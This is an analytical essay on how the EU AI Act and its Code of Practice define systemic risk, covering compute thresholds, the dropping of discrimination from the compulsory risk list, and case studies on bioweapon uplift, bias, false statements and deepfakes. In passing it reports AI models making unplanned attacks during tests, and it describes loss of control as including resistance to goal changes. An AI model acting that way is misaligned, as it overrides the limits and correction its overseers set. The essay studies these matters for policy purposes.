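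The difference affects their argument. They focus on the small version because anyone can download it, and they say it exceeds the Commission's 10^23 guide figure for general-purpose models tenfold. If the rule of thumb is roughly right, the small version falls well short of that figure. The largest version may exceed it, but is available only through the company's own service, which has safety filters.

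Qureshi and colleagues argue that ESM3 meets two of the designation criteria regardless of the compute figure. Annex XIII expressly mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, and published research presents ESM3 as state of the art in protein design.

It is harder to say whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model, which it must be for the Commission to designate it. The argument that it is relies on Recital 98, under which a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as significantly general. ESM3 also performs several distinct tasks, from predicting a protein's shape to proposing new sequences, but all of them concern proteins. Under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model normally generates language, or images or video from text, and models of "weather patterns or physical systems" are among those listed as too narrow.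 The guidelines allow exceptions for unusually general models without these outputs, but a protein model would qualify only if "general" were read broadly.

Despite their paper's title, Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They want the Commission to read "generality" more broadly and then designate the model, and to revise its guidelines. They think a more robust remedy would be to amend the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose.

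The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII is weak evidence that lawmakers regarded protein-only models as general-purpose, because it would be just as useful for a general language model that can also process genetic code. The Act also does not settle whether excelling in one field is enough for "high-impact capabilities" under Article 3(64). ESM3, for example, may exceed the leading general-purpose models at protein design but cannot write a letter. Someone who holds the frontier-only definition could well want ESM3 in the systemic-risk class, since the danger, if it is real, comes from an advanced ability. The condition that the model be general-purpose keeps it out.

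### The dispute over an outdated threshold

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with 10^25 operations or more. The count is undated and covers only public models, so the current total is probably higher. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. Epoch AI separately concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise such thresholds over time.

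Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including ones from previous generations that "likely do not pose systemic risks", and that a regulator with limited staff should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. A single increase would soon be outdated, because by their figures the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, or tenfold in about a year and a half. They therefore suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year or having it move automatically, for example by setting it at one tenth of the largest known training run.

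There is a case for lowering the threshold instead. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so each year more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that some systems now improve by doing more calculation when they answer a question, which a count of training operations may miss. They say the choice between raising and lowering the threshold depends on whether the aim is to see what is coming at the frontier or to cover every model at a given level of ability.

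Supporters of the frontier-only definition of systemic risk want to watch the leading models, so for them the compute threshold should rise as training runs grow. Supporters of the inclusive definition have more reason to lower it as training becomes more efficient, so that it still covers models of the same ability. The Act leans towards following the frontier. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to update the thresholds "when necessary" so that they "reflect the state of the art", and Article 3(64) ties high-impact capabilities to the most advanced models.

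The Commission has not changed the compute threshold. Its online edition of the Act, which incorporates changes up to 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of a press report about an internal note, the Commission decided in February to prioritise a review of the threshold and to "de-prioritise" systemic-risk criteria. It was unclear whether that ruled out new criteria in 2026. Two months later, Bertuzzi wrote that outside experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

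### What a higher number would do to known risks

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the presumption would no longer cover a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, but the model could still belong to the class. If it still matched the most advanced models, Article 51(1)(a) would continue to apply, and the Commission could also designate it. The provider must currently notify the Commission and prove that its model is an exception, whereas under the higher threshold the Commission would have to notice the model and show that it belongs in the class.

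If the model were no longer classified as posing systemic risk, its known faults would remain. Its provider would no longer have the Article 55 duties, only the basic ones. Companies that build the model into recruitment software might have duties for that software, but each sees only its own customers, and none has to find out whether the same fault appears in other companies' products.

Erben and colleagues argue that society adapts, so a model that was once dangerous may cease to be so when newer models help defenders or institutions become more resilient. This is plausible for help with cyberattacks, where defenders can use better models to find and repair the same weaknesses. It is less plausible for prejudice in recruitment, because the release of a more capable model elsewhere does not help an applicant whom the old one describes unfairly. Röttger and colleagues, writing for the same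 Joint Research Centre series, hold that a model's biases can do harm even if it is not highly capable, as long as enough people use it.

Erben and colleagues add that the threshold "does not need to be perfect", because the Commission can still designate models below it. That safeguard depends on how the Commission uses it. To designate a model that has fallen behind the frontier, the Commission would have to decide how much reach counts, but it has reportedly put off work on systemic-risk criteria. If it raises the threshold before it does that work, addressing the known risks of the models that drop out will depend on a power whose scope is still disputed.

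## How the Code of Practice chose its list of risks

The Code of Practice specifies in the most detail which risks a provider in the systemic-risk class must assess. Its Safety and Security chapter makes four compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The first two drafts also listed large-scale discrimination, but it is not one of the four compulsory risks.

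Independent experts wrote the Code. The AI Office selected them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups and gave them legal advice. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the three groups that dealt with systemic risk.

### From six risks to four

The AI Office published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an overview by the Washington think tank CSIS. The law firms DLA Piper (2024) and Gilbert + Tobin report the same six risks from that draft: offensive cyber capabilities; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated use of models for AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

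Participants had two weeks to comment. The AI Office's feedback form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), asked them what makes a risk systemic, which risks to add, and how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Each answer could be up to 500 characters, or roughly 80 words.

In December, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) reduced the list to five by making automated AI research part of a broader item, "loss of human oversight". It kept discrimination and gave two examples: the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions, and a model that passes discriminatory patterns on to many products built with it. The old recruitment model that is biased against certain surnames would fit both.

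The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, March 2025) kept only four compulsory risks. It moved discrimination to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration", alongside privacy, freedom of expression and sexual abuse imagery. Discrimination had been compulsory in the second draft, from December 2024, which already listed privacy and abusive imagery only as additional risks to consider.

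| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Listed | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
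| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Compulsory | Only if the provider finds it systemic | Only if the provider finds it systemic |
| Privacy, sexual abuse imagery | Not among the six | To be considered | Only if the provider finds it systemic | Only if the provider finds it systemic |

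### Why discrimination came off the list

In a short note to the third draft, the chairs said they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the omitted risks serious but thought other rules dealt with them better, and named the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, the EU's data protection law and its two laws on digital platforms. They did not mention discrimination by name, but it was the only item removed from the list since December, so their explanation must cover it.

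The first reason follows the wording of Article 3(65), but the chairs offered no comparison of models to support it. They had also applied the same condition three months earlier, when they chose the five risks in the second draft. "Specific to high-impact capabilities" was the first consideration they listed for that choice, and discrimination was one of the five risks. The legal text had not changed in between, so either they had come to read it more strictly or they had changed their minds about discrimination. The chairs didn't say which in the note.

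The distinction the chairs draw in the drafts between a model's capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do) may help to explain this. The second draft attributes discrimination to "model propensities", and the third draft requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A prejudice against certain surnames is a tendency, so it fits that requirement poorly.

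However, this cannot be the whole explanation, because the third draft's description of loss of control also includes propensities, such as a model's resistance to having its goals changed. The chairs could reasonably answer that such a tendency is dangerous only in a very capable model, while prejudice does harm even in a weak one, but they didn't draw this distinction themselves.

The chairs' other reason, that other laws already cover some risks, is about policy. Article 3(65) does not exclude a risk on that ground. Avoiding duplicate work is sensible if the other law deals with the risk. But the EU has since postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in employment, which were part of the protection the chairs had in mind, so a job applicant whom a biased model describes unfairly cannot yet rely on them.

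When the third draft came out, Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, made a comparison that bears on this second reason. She said that regulators set safety standards for a car engine and do not separately certify every vehicle model built with it. She was commenting on the Code in general, not on its list of risks. But if the comparison is right, the company that trains a model should check it for bias, since one check could cover all the products that use the model.

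The AI Office may also have influenced the change. In a box in the second draft, it pointed out that all providers must interpret "systemic risk" the same way, whether or not they sign the Code, so parts of the list might belong in its own guidelines. If the chairs expected the AI Office to take over the definition, they had a reason to keep their list short and easy to defend. This is a guess based on the timing, because neither draft records a request to remove discrimination from the list.

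### Who took part and what they wanted

The chairs received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the opening statement of the third draft. They also held workshops for model providers, which the second draft already mentions. In March 2025, when discrimination was no longer on the list, the European Commission announced further workshops for providers and for representatives of EU governments. It added that the chairs planned to invite civil-society groups and companies that build on models to additional workshops.

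Providers thus had their own channel before civil-society groups did, although everyone in the process could join the working groups. ALLAI, a Dutch AI policy organisation, says in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) that it took part in several consultations and presented its views to the working groups on the safety chapter.

Earlier access does not prove that providers caused the change. The chairs did not credit feedback for removing discrimination, though they did credit it for several other edits, such as renaming "loss of human oversight" and making risk tiers optional for risks outside the main list. (Risk tiers are levels of danger that a company defines in advance, including at least one it would not accept.)

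Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, published its objections to the first draft's list on 12 December 2024. Its *EU AI Act* (2024) argued that the list gave too much weight to remote dangers and missed the most likely one, unintended harm from companies putting immature AI into important services on a very large scale. Its examples include a worldwide computer outage caused by faulty AI-written code, and errors in software that summarises a person's history to decide on unemployment benefits.

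Of the six items, it considered weapons assistance a remote concern and loss of control speculative and not clearly defined. It argued that manipulation depended too much on context to be tested in the model alone, and that automated AI research could at most make other risks worse. It found better evidence for cyber offence and discrimination, but thought it unclear how even these harms related to anything measurable in a model.

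Hugging Face also suggested that the listed risks were an easy starting point for a group seeking measures that developers would accept, because several large developers had already published safety plans on them. It thought this put smaller companies at a disadvantage, because they depend on openly available research, while large firms can afford to build defences against dangers on which there is little shared evidence. Many of those smaller companies share their models on Hugging Face's platform, so the argument also serves its own interests.

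The second draft, published the same month, partly supports the explanation. One of the chairs' criteria was "established practice", meaning that model providers, scientists or others had already shown that parts of a risk could be assessed. Risks that large developers already test for easily meet this criterion. But the chairs also considered whether international bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations recognised the risk, and discrimination passed all the criteria in that draft, so the criteria alone did not produce the developers' list. Removing discrimination in March brought the Code's list closer to the developers' list and took away one of the two items for which Hugging Face saw better evidence.

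Hugging Face's legal argument is weaker, because it treated "high-impact capabilities" as abilities that companies advertise for important work, such as writing secure code for critical systems. Article 3(64) instead defines them by comparison with the most advanced models. Hugging Face's judgement of loss of control is also out of date, since models from OpenAI and Anthropic have made unplanned attacks on other companies during tests.

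Hugging Face's strongest argument was that choices about training data and about where to use a model usually affect systemic risk much more than small gains in performance do. If so, a definition tied to capabilities would miss many risks. Hugging Face gave no measurements for this, but the surname prejudice fits the claim, because better benchmark scores would not remove a pattern learned from the data.

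As an alternative, it proposed grouping risks by how they arise: inappropriate use of AI in critical settings, threats to information security that come from scale, and abuse that AI makes much cheaper. Independent researchers would study these risks, perhaps directed by the scientific panel, and developers would supply the information they needed. The chairs did not adopt this structure, but the final text lists major accidents and risks to critical sectors among the examples a provider must draw on.

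### How the final text sorts risks

The Commission released the final Code on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, kept the four compulsory risks and set out a fuller procedure for other risks.

Measure 2.1 sets out the procedure. A signatory must always identify the four specified systemic risks, whether or not its own model makes them worse. To identify any others, it must list candidates, analyse each one and decide which are systemic. Three parts of Appendix 1 guide this work.

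Appendix 1.1 takes its five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, directly from the list of negative effects in Article 3(65). It also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health, and democratic processes, as well as child sexual abuse material.

Appendix 1.2 lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, all taken from Article 3(65): it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact can spread across the value chain. The appendix also lists six "contributing" characteristics: the risk increases with the model's capabilities or may emerge at the frontier, it increases with the model's reach, it can materialise quickly, it can trigger other risks, it is hard to reverse, and a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

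Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk, including capabilities, propensities such as discriminatory bias, and circumstances such as the number of users. The final text adds a source that was not in the third draft, "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights".

These changes give fundamental rights more weight than the third draft did in March. The chairs' note to that draft described additional risks that providers "may choose" to assess, although the measure itself already required providers to select other foreseeable risks specific to their model's high-impact capabilities. The final text requires every signatory to go through the five types of risk and draw on the examples. The new wording partly addresses CDT's objection to the third draft, but it does not restore discrimination to the compulsory list.

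The appendix also bears on what "specific" means, because it lists a risk's increase with capability separately, as a merely contributing characteristic. Under the level reading, this would add little, since almost any risk that passes the test would increase with capability. The list makes more sense if a risk can be specific to advanced capabilities without growing as they grow, as the causal version of the presence reading allows.

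But the descriptions of the four specified risks support the level reading. Weapons assistance and cyber offence each include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, and manipulation includes "significantly enhancing" the means of persuasion. Like the level reading, these descriptions use what was possible before as the point of comparison. The chairs probably did not have one consistent interpretation of the word.

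### Discrimination under Measure 2.1, step by step

In the recruitment example, the developer's newest model is in the systemic-risk class and has inherited the old model's bias against certain surnames.

The company first decides whether discrimination belongs on its list of candidate risks. It does, because Appendix 1.1 gives non-discrimination as an example and the candidates are risks that "could" be systemic. The company also has to consider any relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel, and incidents involving its own model and similar ones, including any in which other companies' models have treated applicants unfairly in the same way.

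Next it analyses the risk. If many employers use the model, the risk clearly has two of the essential characteristics, because the effect on fundamental rights is large and spreads through many products. The risk also has several contributing characteristics, because it increases with reach and a person who has lost a job offer may not get it back. Appendix 1.3 lists both discriminatory bias and a large number of users as sources of risk.

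The remaining essential characteristic is specificity, for which the company has to choose a reading. If the prejudice comes from the training data and is no stronger in the new model, it meets this criterion only on the broad presence reading. The Code does not prescribe a reading, an older model for comparison or a test. Contributing characteristics cannot make up for a missing essential one, so without specificity the prejudice would not qualify even if its reach were enormous.

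If the company decides that the risk is systemic, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, judge whether the risk is acceptable and reduce it if not. According to Samwald and colleagues, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests. Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too, with access to a version that has as few safeguards as possible. The chapter requires none of this for a risk that the company decides is not systemic.

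The company making this decision therefore saves money by answering no. Specificity is also where a company can most easily exploit the ambiguity that Karathanasis warned about in *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*. It only has to argue that older models have the same prejudice, and can do so while admitting that the prejudice exists and harms people.

There are some limits on a company's choice. Signatories have agreed to interpret the appendix in good faith when in doubt, considering the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition. They must tell the AI Office what measures they have taken and give it their full Safety and Security Framework, which describes how they manage systemic risks. They must review that framework at least once a year after a model's release, and sooner if serious incidents suggest that the risks are not acceptable. The Commission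 can also disagree with a company's choice, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with Article 55.

The third draft gave outsiders less information than the second. The second draft required companies to publish their frameworks and model reports, with sensitive parts removed. The third required this only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company that has decided discrimination is not a systemic risk can easily conclude that it need not publish its reasons.

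### Safe reference models

Appendix 2 lets a signatory do less work on a new model that is about as safe as an existing one, called a safe reference model. This status applies to one systemic risk at a time, so a model can qualify for cyber offence, for example, but not for manipulation.

A model can qualify in two ways. Its provider may have completed the Code's full assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, or the model may have been on the market before the Code was published. In both cases, the signatory must know enough about how the model was built and how it behaves, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

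The new model then has to meet three conditions. The provider must not foresee a materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. And there must be no known difference between the models, such as in their safeguards or tendencies, that could materially increase the risk.

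If a provider's 2024 model answers 61% of a set of questions about dangerous biology correctly (the figures are invented), a cheaper new model that answers 60% could meet the benchmark condition, but one that answers 75% could not. The rule therefore helps mainly with smaller and cheaper models, and hardly at all with a new model that is more capable than any before it. When a model qualifies, its provider does not need outside evaluators for that risk and may be able to skip or shorten other parts of the assessment.

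The third draft had a narrower version, in which a "safe originator model" had to have gone through the Code's own risk process and the new model had to derive directly from that model, for example through fine-tuning. In a note to that measure, the chairs warned that too broad a definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole", and asked for critical feedback. In the final text, they no longer required the new model to derive directly from the earlier one, and they allowed older models that had never undergone the Code's assessment to qualify.

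An untested level of risk can therefore become the baseline for risks that older models already carry. Suppose the 2024 model gives some help with weapons, and nobody has examined how much. If its provider has no particular reason for concern, the new model may give the same amount of help and count as similarly safe. The condition about reasonable grounds is meant to prevent abuse, but a provider that has never looked for a problem will rarely have grounds to suspect one. Samwald and colleagues also assume that a signatory has sufficient visibility into every model it developed itself, so the signatory does not have to prove that it knows the old model well.

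The rule can be defended on practical grounds. Testing every minor variant in full would take people away from the models that need them most, and a year or two of wide use without serious harm is some evidence that a model is safe. That evidence is stronger for harms that are easy to notice. A large cyberattack would probably be discovered, but applicants whom a model describes unfairly may never find out.

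The rule covers discrimination only if the provider has already identified it as a systemic risk. Even then, the benchmark condition is a poor check, because a model that scores lower on a test of ability is not necessarily less biased. Checking for bias would require a direct test, which the new model could pass even if it were just as biased as the old one.

If evidence later shows that the old model's risk was unacceptable, that model loses its status as a reference. The provider of the new model then has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessment it skipped.

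## What each definition includes and excludes: six cases

How the definitions differ in practice depends on how "specific" is interpreted and on facts about models. Applying the level reading, in particular, requires measuring how much more the most advanced models worsen a risk than weaker ones do.

Researchers have seldom compared stronger and weaker models in this way. Most studies of whether models help people do dangerous things compare people who have a model with people who have none, and most studies of model errors count the errors without measuring the harm they cause. The verdicts for several of the six risks are therefore inferences from experiments designed for other purposes.

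### Biological and chemical weapons

The harm would come from someone using a model to make a pathogen or poison they could not have made otherwise. Most people agree on how severe that would be but disagree about how likely it is, and especially about how much a model helps someone with little laboratory experience.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a fully equipped laboratory, without human guidance or written protocols, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 also had the leading models from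 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Only four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that chance easily explains. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, but this difference fell just short of the usual standard for a reliable result. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

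The trial does not rule out that models help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the work but had no authority over its design. The more serious limitation is that the models date from mid-2025, and developers have released much better ones since.

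*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a far larger effect for work on a computer. Across eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The two results are compatible. A model can explain a procedure, but much laboratory work depends on manual skill and observation, and both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

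Neither experiment had a group using an older model, so neither makes the comparison that the level reading requires. The laboratory trial does suggest an upper limit on the improvement over older models. For a typical task, the mid-2025 models' improvement over the internet alone was probably no more than a factor of 2.6. If using an older model is no worse than using none, their improvement over an older model cannot have been larger. Even a doubling could count as "significantly higher" when the possible harm is a catastrophe, but the trial cannot establish that a doubling occurred.

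Developers' assessments come closer to comparing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 distinguishes two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new kinds. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, although it finds this hard to establish with full confidence. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, partly because the model's original ideas are weak, its strategic judgement is poor and it makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. In a published outside review, MCNAIR notes that most of the CB-2 finding depends on such failures in tests with human participants.

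Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, which belongs to a less capable class of models, could give only limited help to people otherwise unable to make such weapons. It thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These judgements concern different attackers, so they can't be compared directly, even though they seem to show the gap that the level reading requires. Anthropic treats the later Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too, so the gap between classes also narrowed quickly.

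The most advanced models differ very little from one another. On a test of virology questions with images, where human experts average 0.22, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. On an earlier version of the test, Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5. Biologists who had tried to plan attacks with both Mythos models rated the newer one as equally or less helpful. A provider that compared its new model with its previous one could therefore report no increase in risk.

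On the level reading, weapons assistance counts if the comparison is with clearly older models. On the category reading, help with known weapons doesn't count if older models already give some, but help with new kinds of weapon might, because it would first appear in the most advanced models. On the presence reading, the risk counts because the help comes from advanced scientific ability. It also counts under the inclusive definition, and would still count after cheaper models had caught up.

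### Cyber offence

Cyber offence is classified in almost the same way. The category reading excludes it because older models already give attackers some help. The level reading includes it as long as the most advanced models help attackers significantly more than older ones do, and the presence reading includes it because the help comes from an advanced ability. The inclusive definition would also cover an older model that attackers could foreseeably use to do large-scale damage.

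### Discrimination at scale

A model discriminates at scale when it treats people worse because of their origin, sex or another protected characteristic, in so many decisions that whole groups lose access to jobs, homes or credit. The old recruitment model, which is biased against certain surnames, could do this if enough employers used it.

Hacker and colleagues review research on whether bias grows or shrinks as models advance, and the findings conflict. In 2021, Bender, Gebru and others argued that greater scale often amplifies bias, because more training text brings in more of society's prejudices. Anthropic's researchers later found that further training on feedback can reduce some explicit biases in large models. In 2024, Jeong and others compared many models and found that bias depended heavily on the model and context, and that larger models were not reliably fairer.

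Implicit bias is harder to detect, because a model may reject a prejudice when asked about it directly and still make prejudiced associations in its work. According to research that Hacker and colleagues cite, this bias seems to increase with size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models. If that held generally, discrimination could count as a systemic risk on the level reading. But this is one finding among mixed results, and size is only a rough guide to how advanced a model is, because developers keep making smaller models more capable.

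Hacker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk under the Act. They acknowledge that the evidence on bias is mixed, but argue that companies are particularly likely to use the most advanced models for many purposes, so the same bias does more damage. In their view, the combination of wider use, greater trust from users and persistent subtle bias links the threat to the most advanced models.

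Much of this argument is about reach. Suppose an old model and a new one each cause employers to unfairly reject 2 in every 100 applicants from some group (the figures are invented). If employers use the new model for a million of these applicants and the old one for 100,000, the new model harms 20,000 people and the old one 2,000. If they used both models for the same number of applicants, the harm would be the same.

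The gap between 20,000 and 2,000 comes from market share, not capability, so it does not help meet the specificity requirement. Hacker and colleagues also give no figures for how widely companies use advanced and less advanced models. Their abstract lists discrimination at scale among the risks "falling outside current definitions", which is hard to reconcile with their later conclusion.

Their point about trust is more promising. If recruiters check an old model's rankings but accept a new model's without checking, the same prejudice would deny more applicants a fair chance, even if both models had the same number of users. The new model's greater ability would then raise the level of risk, but Hacker and colleagues cite no measurement of this effect. It is therefore unclear whether discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk on the level reading as they define it. It would clearly qualify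 only if reach counts.

Their argument about the impact on the Union market is more persuasive. Biased hiring keeps employers from finding the best workers, and biased credit scoring cuts groups off from capital, so the effects are economic even if "market" has a narrow meaning. They prefer a wider meaning, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal structure that makes the Union market what it is, but they concede that the wording does not settle which meaning is correct.

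The category reading excludes discrimination because older models discriminate too. The presence reading includes it if ordinary abilities such as writing and ranking text are enough to qualify, but the narrower causal version excludes it unless the prejudice arises from an advanced ability. The inclusive definition covers discrimination by any model that affects enough people seriously enough.

To test whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a company may need data on people's ethnic origin, which data protection law restricts. The European Union's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds Article 4a, which exceptionally allows providers of AI models to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The article expressly creates no duty to look for bias, so a provider that leaves discrimination out of its systemic risks can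 choose whether to test for it.

### False statements

Language models sometimes present an invented fact, source or event as real. ChatGPT, for example, wrongly connected a Norwegian man with the murder of children. Hacker and colleagues would not call such a case systemic if it remained exceptional, even though it is grave for the person concerned. In their view, false statements become systemic when people meet so many plausible ones that they lose trust in shared sources of information, including evidence in court. The inclusive definition could reasonably draw its line there too, since otherwise it would include even minor errors, such as a wrong birthday.

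Error rates have generally fallen as models have advanced. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chelli and others, who found false or misleading output at a rate of 40% with GPT-3.5 and 29% with its successor GPT-4. They also cite a 2025 study by Magesh and others, who found rates of 17% for LexisNexis' legal research tool and 33% for Thomson Reuters'. The two studies used different tasks, so their rates cannot be compared, but the second shows that products for professionals also make many errors.

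The newest models do not fit a simple downward trend. Anthropic found in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1, when answering factual questions from memory, declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, within the margin of error, and higher than every other Claude model's. But it was less likely than earlier models to invent material that the user had not supplied or to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

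A model can answer more questions correctly than another and still make more false statements. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions, getting 70 right and 10 wrong, and another answers 95, getting 77 right and 18 wrong. If the score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, the models get 60 and 59. But a person who believes everything they read would believe 10 falsehoods from the first model and 18 from the second. A provider that reports only a net score would hide this difference.

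Still, the level reading compares the most advanced models with weaker ones, not with their immediate predecessors, and errors seem to become rarer across that wider gap in capability. This reading therefore tends to exclude false statements. The main argument against excluding them is that each one may do more harm. Hacker and colleagues suggest that advanced models may express false information more convincingly and support it with sources that look correct, so people are more likely to act on it.

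When the error rate falls from 40% to 29%, people would have to act on each error about 1.4 times as often for the total harm to stay the same. For the newer model to pose a significantly higher risk, they would have to act on errors even more often, or each error would have to do more harm. This is possible, particularly if people stop checking a model that is usually right. Researchers can't test this by measuring error rates alone, because they would have to observe what readers do with the errors.

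Hacker and colleagues see "a narrow road" to including false statements, at best. They are more cautious here than on discrimination, although wider use and greater trust would make false statements more harmful too. If those factors make discrimination specific to the most advanced models, it is hard to see why they would not do the same for false statements. At equal reach, the level reading would leave discrimination uncertain and probably exclude false statements.

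If the definition excluded false output, other rules would only partly fill the gap. Companies must consider false output when they manage the risks of high-risk AI systems, but Hacker and colleagues note that many ordinary chatbots are not classed as high-risk. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has its own concept of systemic risk and can cover false statements about elections or individuals, but only when a very large platform or search engine builds the model into its service.

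The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science on general-purpose AI, uses "systemic" in a different sense from the Act. It lists harmful errors among the harms already occurring, but classes them as malfunctions and reserves "systemic risks" for the effects of widespread deployment on society and the economy. A reader who applied that classification to Article 3(65) could exclude false statements for a reason that is not in the Act.

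The category reading excludes false statements because all language models make them. The presence reading includes them if producing text counts as a high-impact capability. The causal reading includes them only where the harm depends on an advanced ability, such as building a persuasive argument around a false source.

### Intimate images without consent

A "nudification" tool turns an ordinary photograph of a real person into a realistic image of that person naked or in a sexual act. According to Euronews (2026), women and girls make up 99% of the victims of deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, video or sound of a person), and threats to publish sexual images raise the odds of suicide attempts and self-harm. The tools also produce images of child sexual abuse.

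This harm does not depend on the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues use it as an example of severe damage from image models far from the frontier. Some leading general-purpose models cannot make such images directly. Claude, for example, produces only text, according to Anthropic's system card. An older image model is enough to humiliate someone, though a newer one may make the result more realistic or the tool easier to use.

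The best-known case involved Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Grok contributed to millions of nonconsensual sexually explicit images, some of minors. Although Grok's developer also builds advanced language models, the case became so large because many people could use the tool and spread the results on a platform where they already had accounts. Hacker and colleagues therefore treat it as an example of what happens when a company combines a model with a platform.

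These images are therefore not a systemic risk under the level reading, and even more clearly not under the category reading. They could be one under the presence reading if generating images is a high-impact capability, and they are one under the inclusive definition because the tools are widespread and the harm to victims is serious.

The EU instead dealt with them through a ban in the AI Act itself. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, supported the ban. Its staff members Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* that existing law, such as the Digital Services Act, mainly addresses how the images spread on platforms. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped to draft the ban, told Entrevue that he had wanted to tackle the technology instead of "reprimanding platforms". His colleague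 Michael McNamara credited Parliament with fighting for the ban, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

The July 2026 amendment added the ban to Article 5, the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or sound of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A company may not put such a system on the market in either of two situations:

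- The system is intended to produce the material.
- Producing it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

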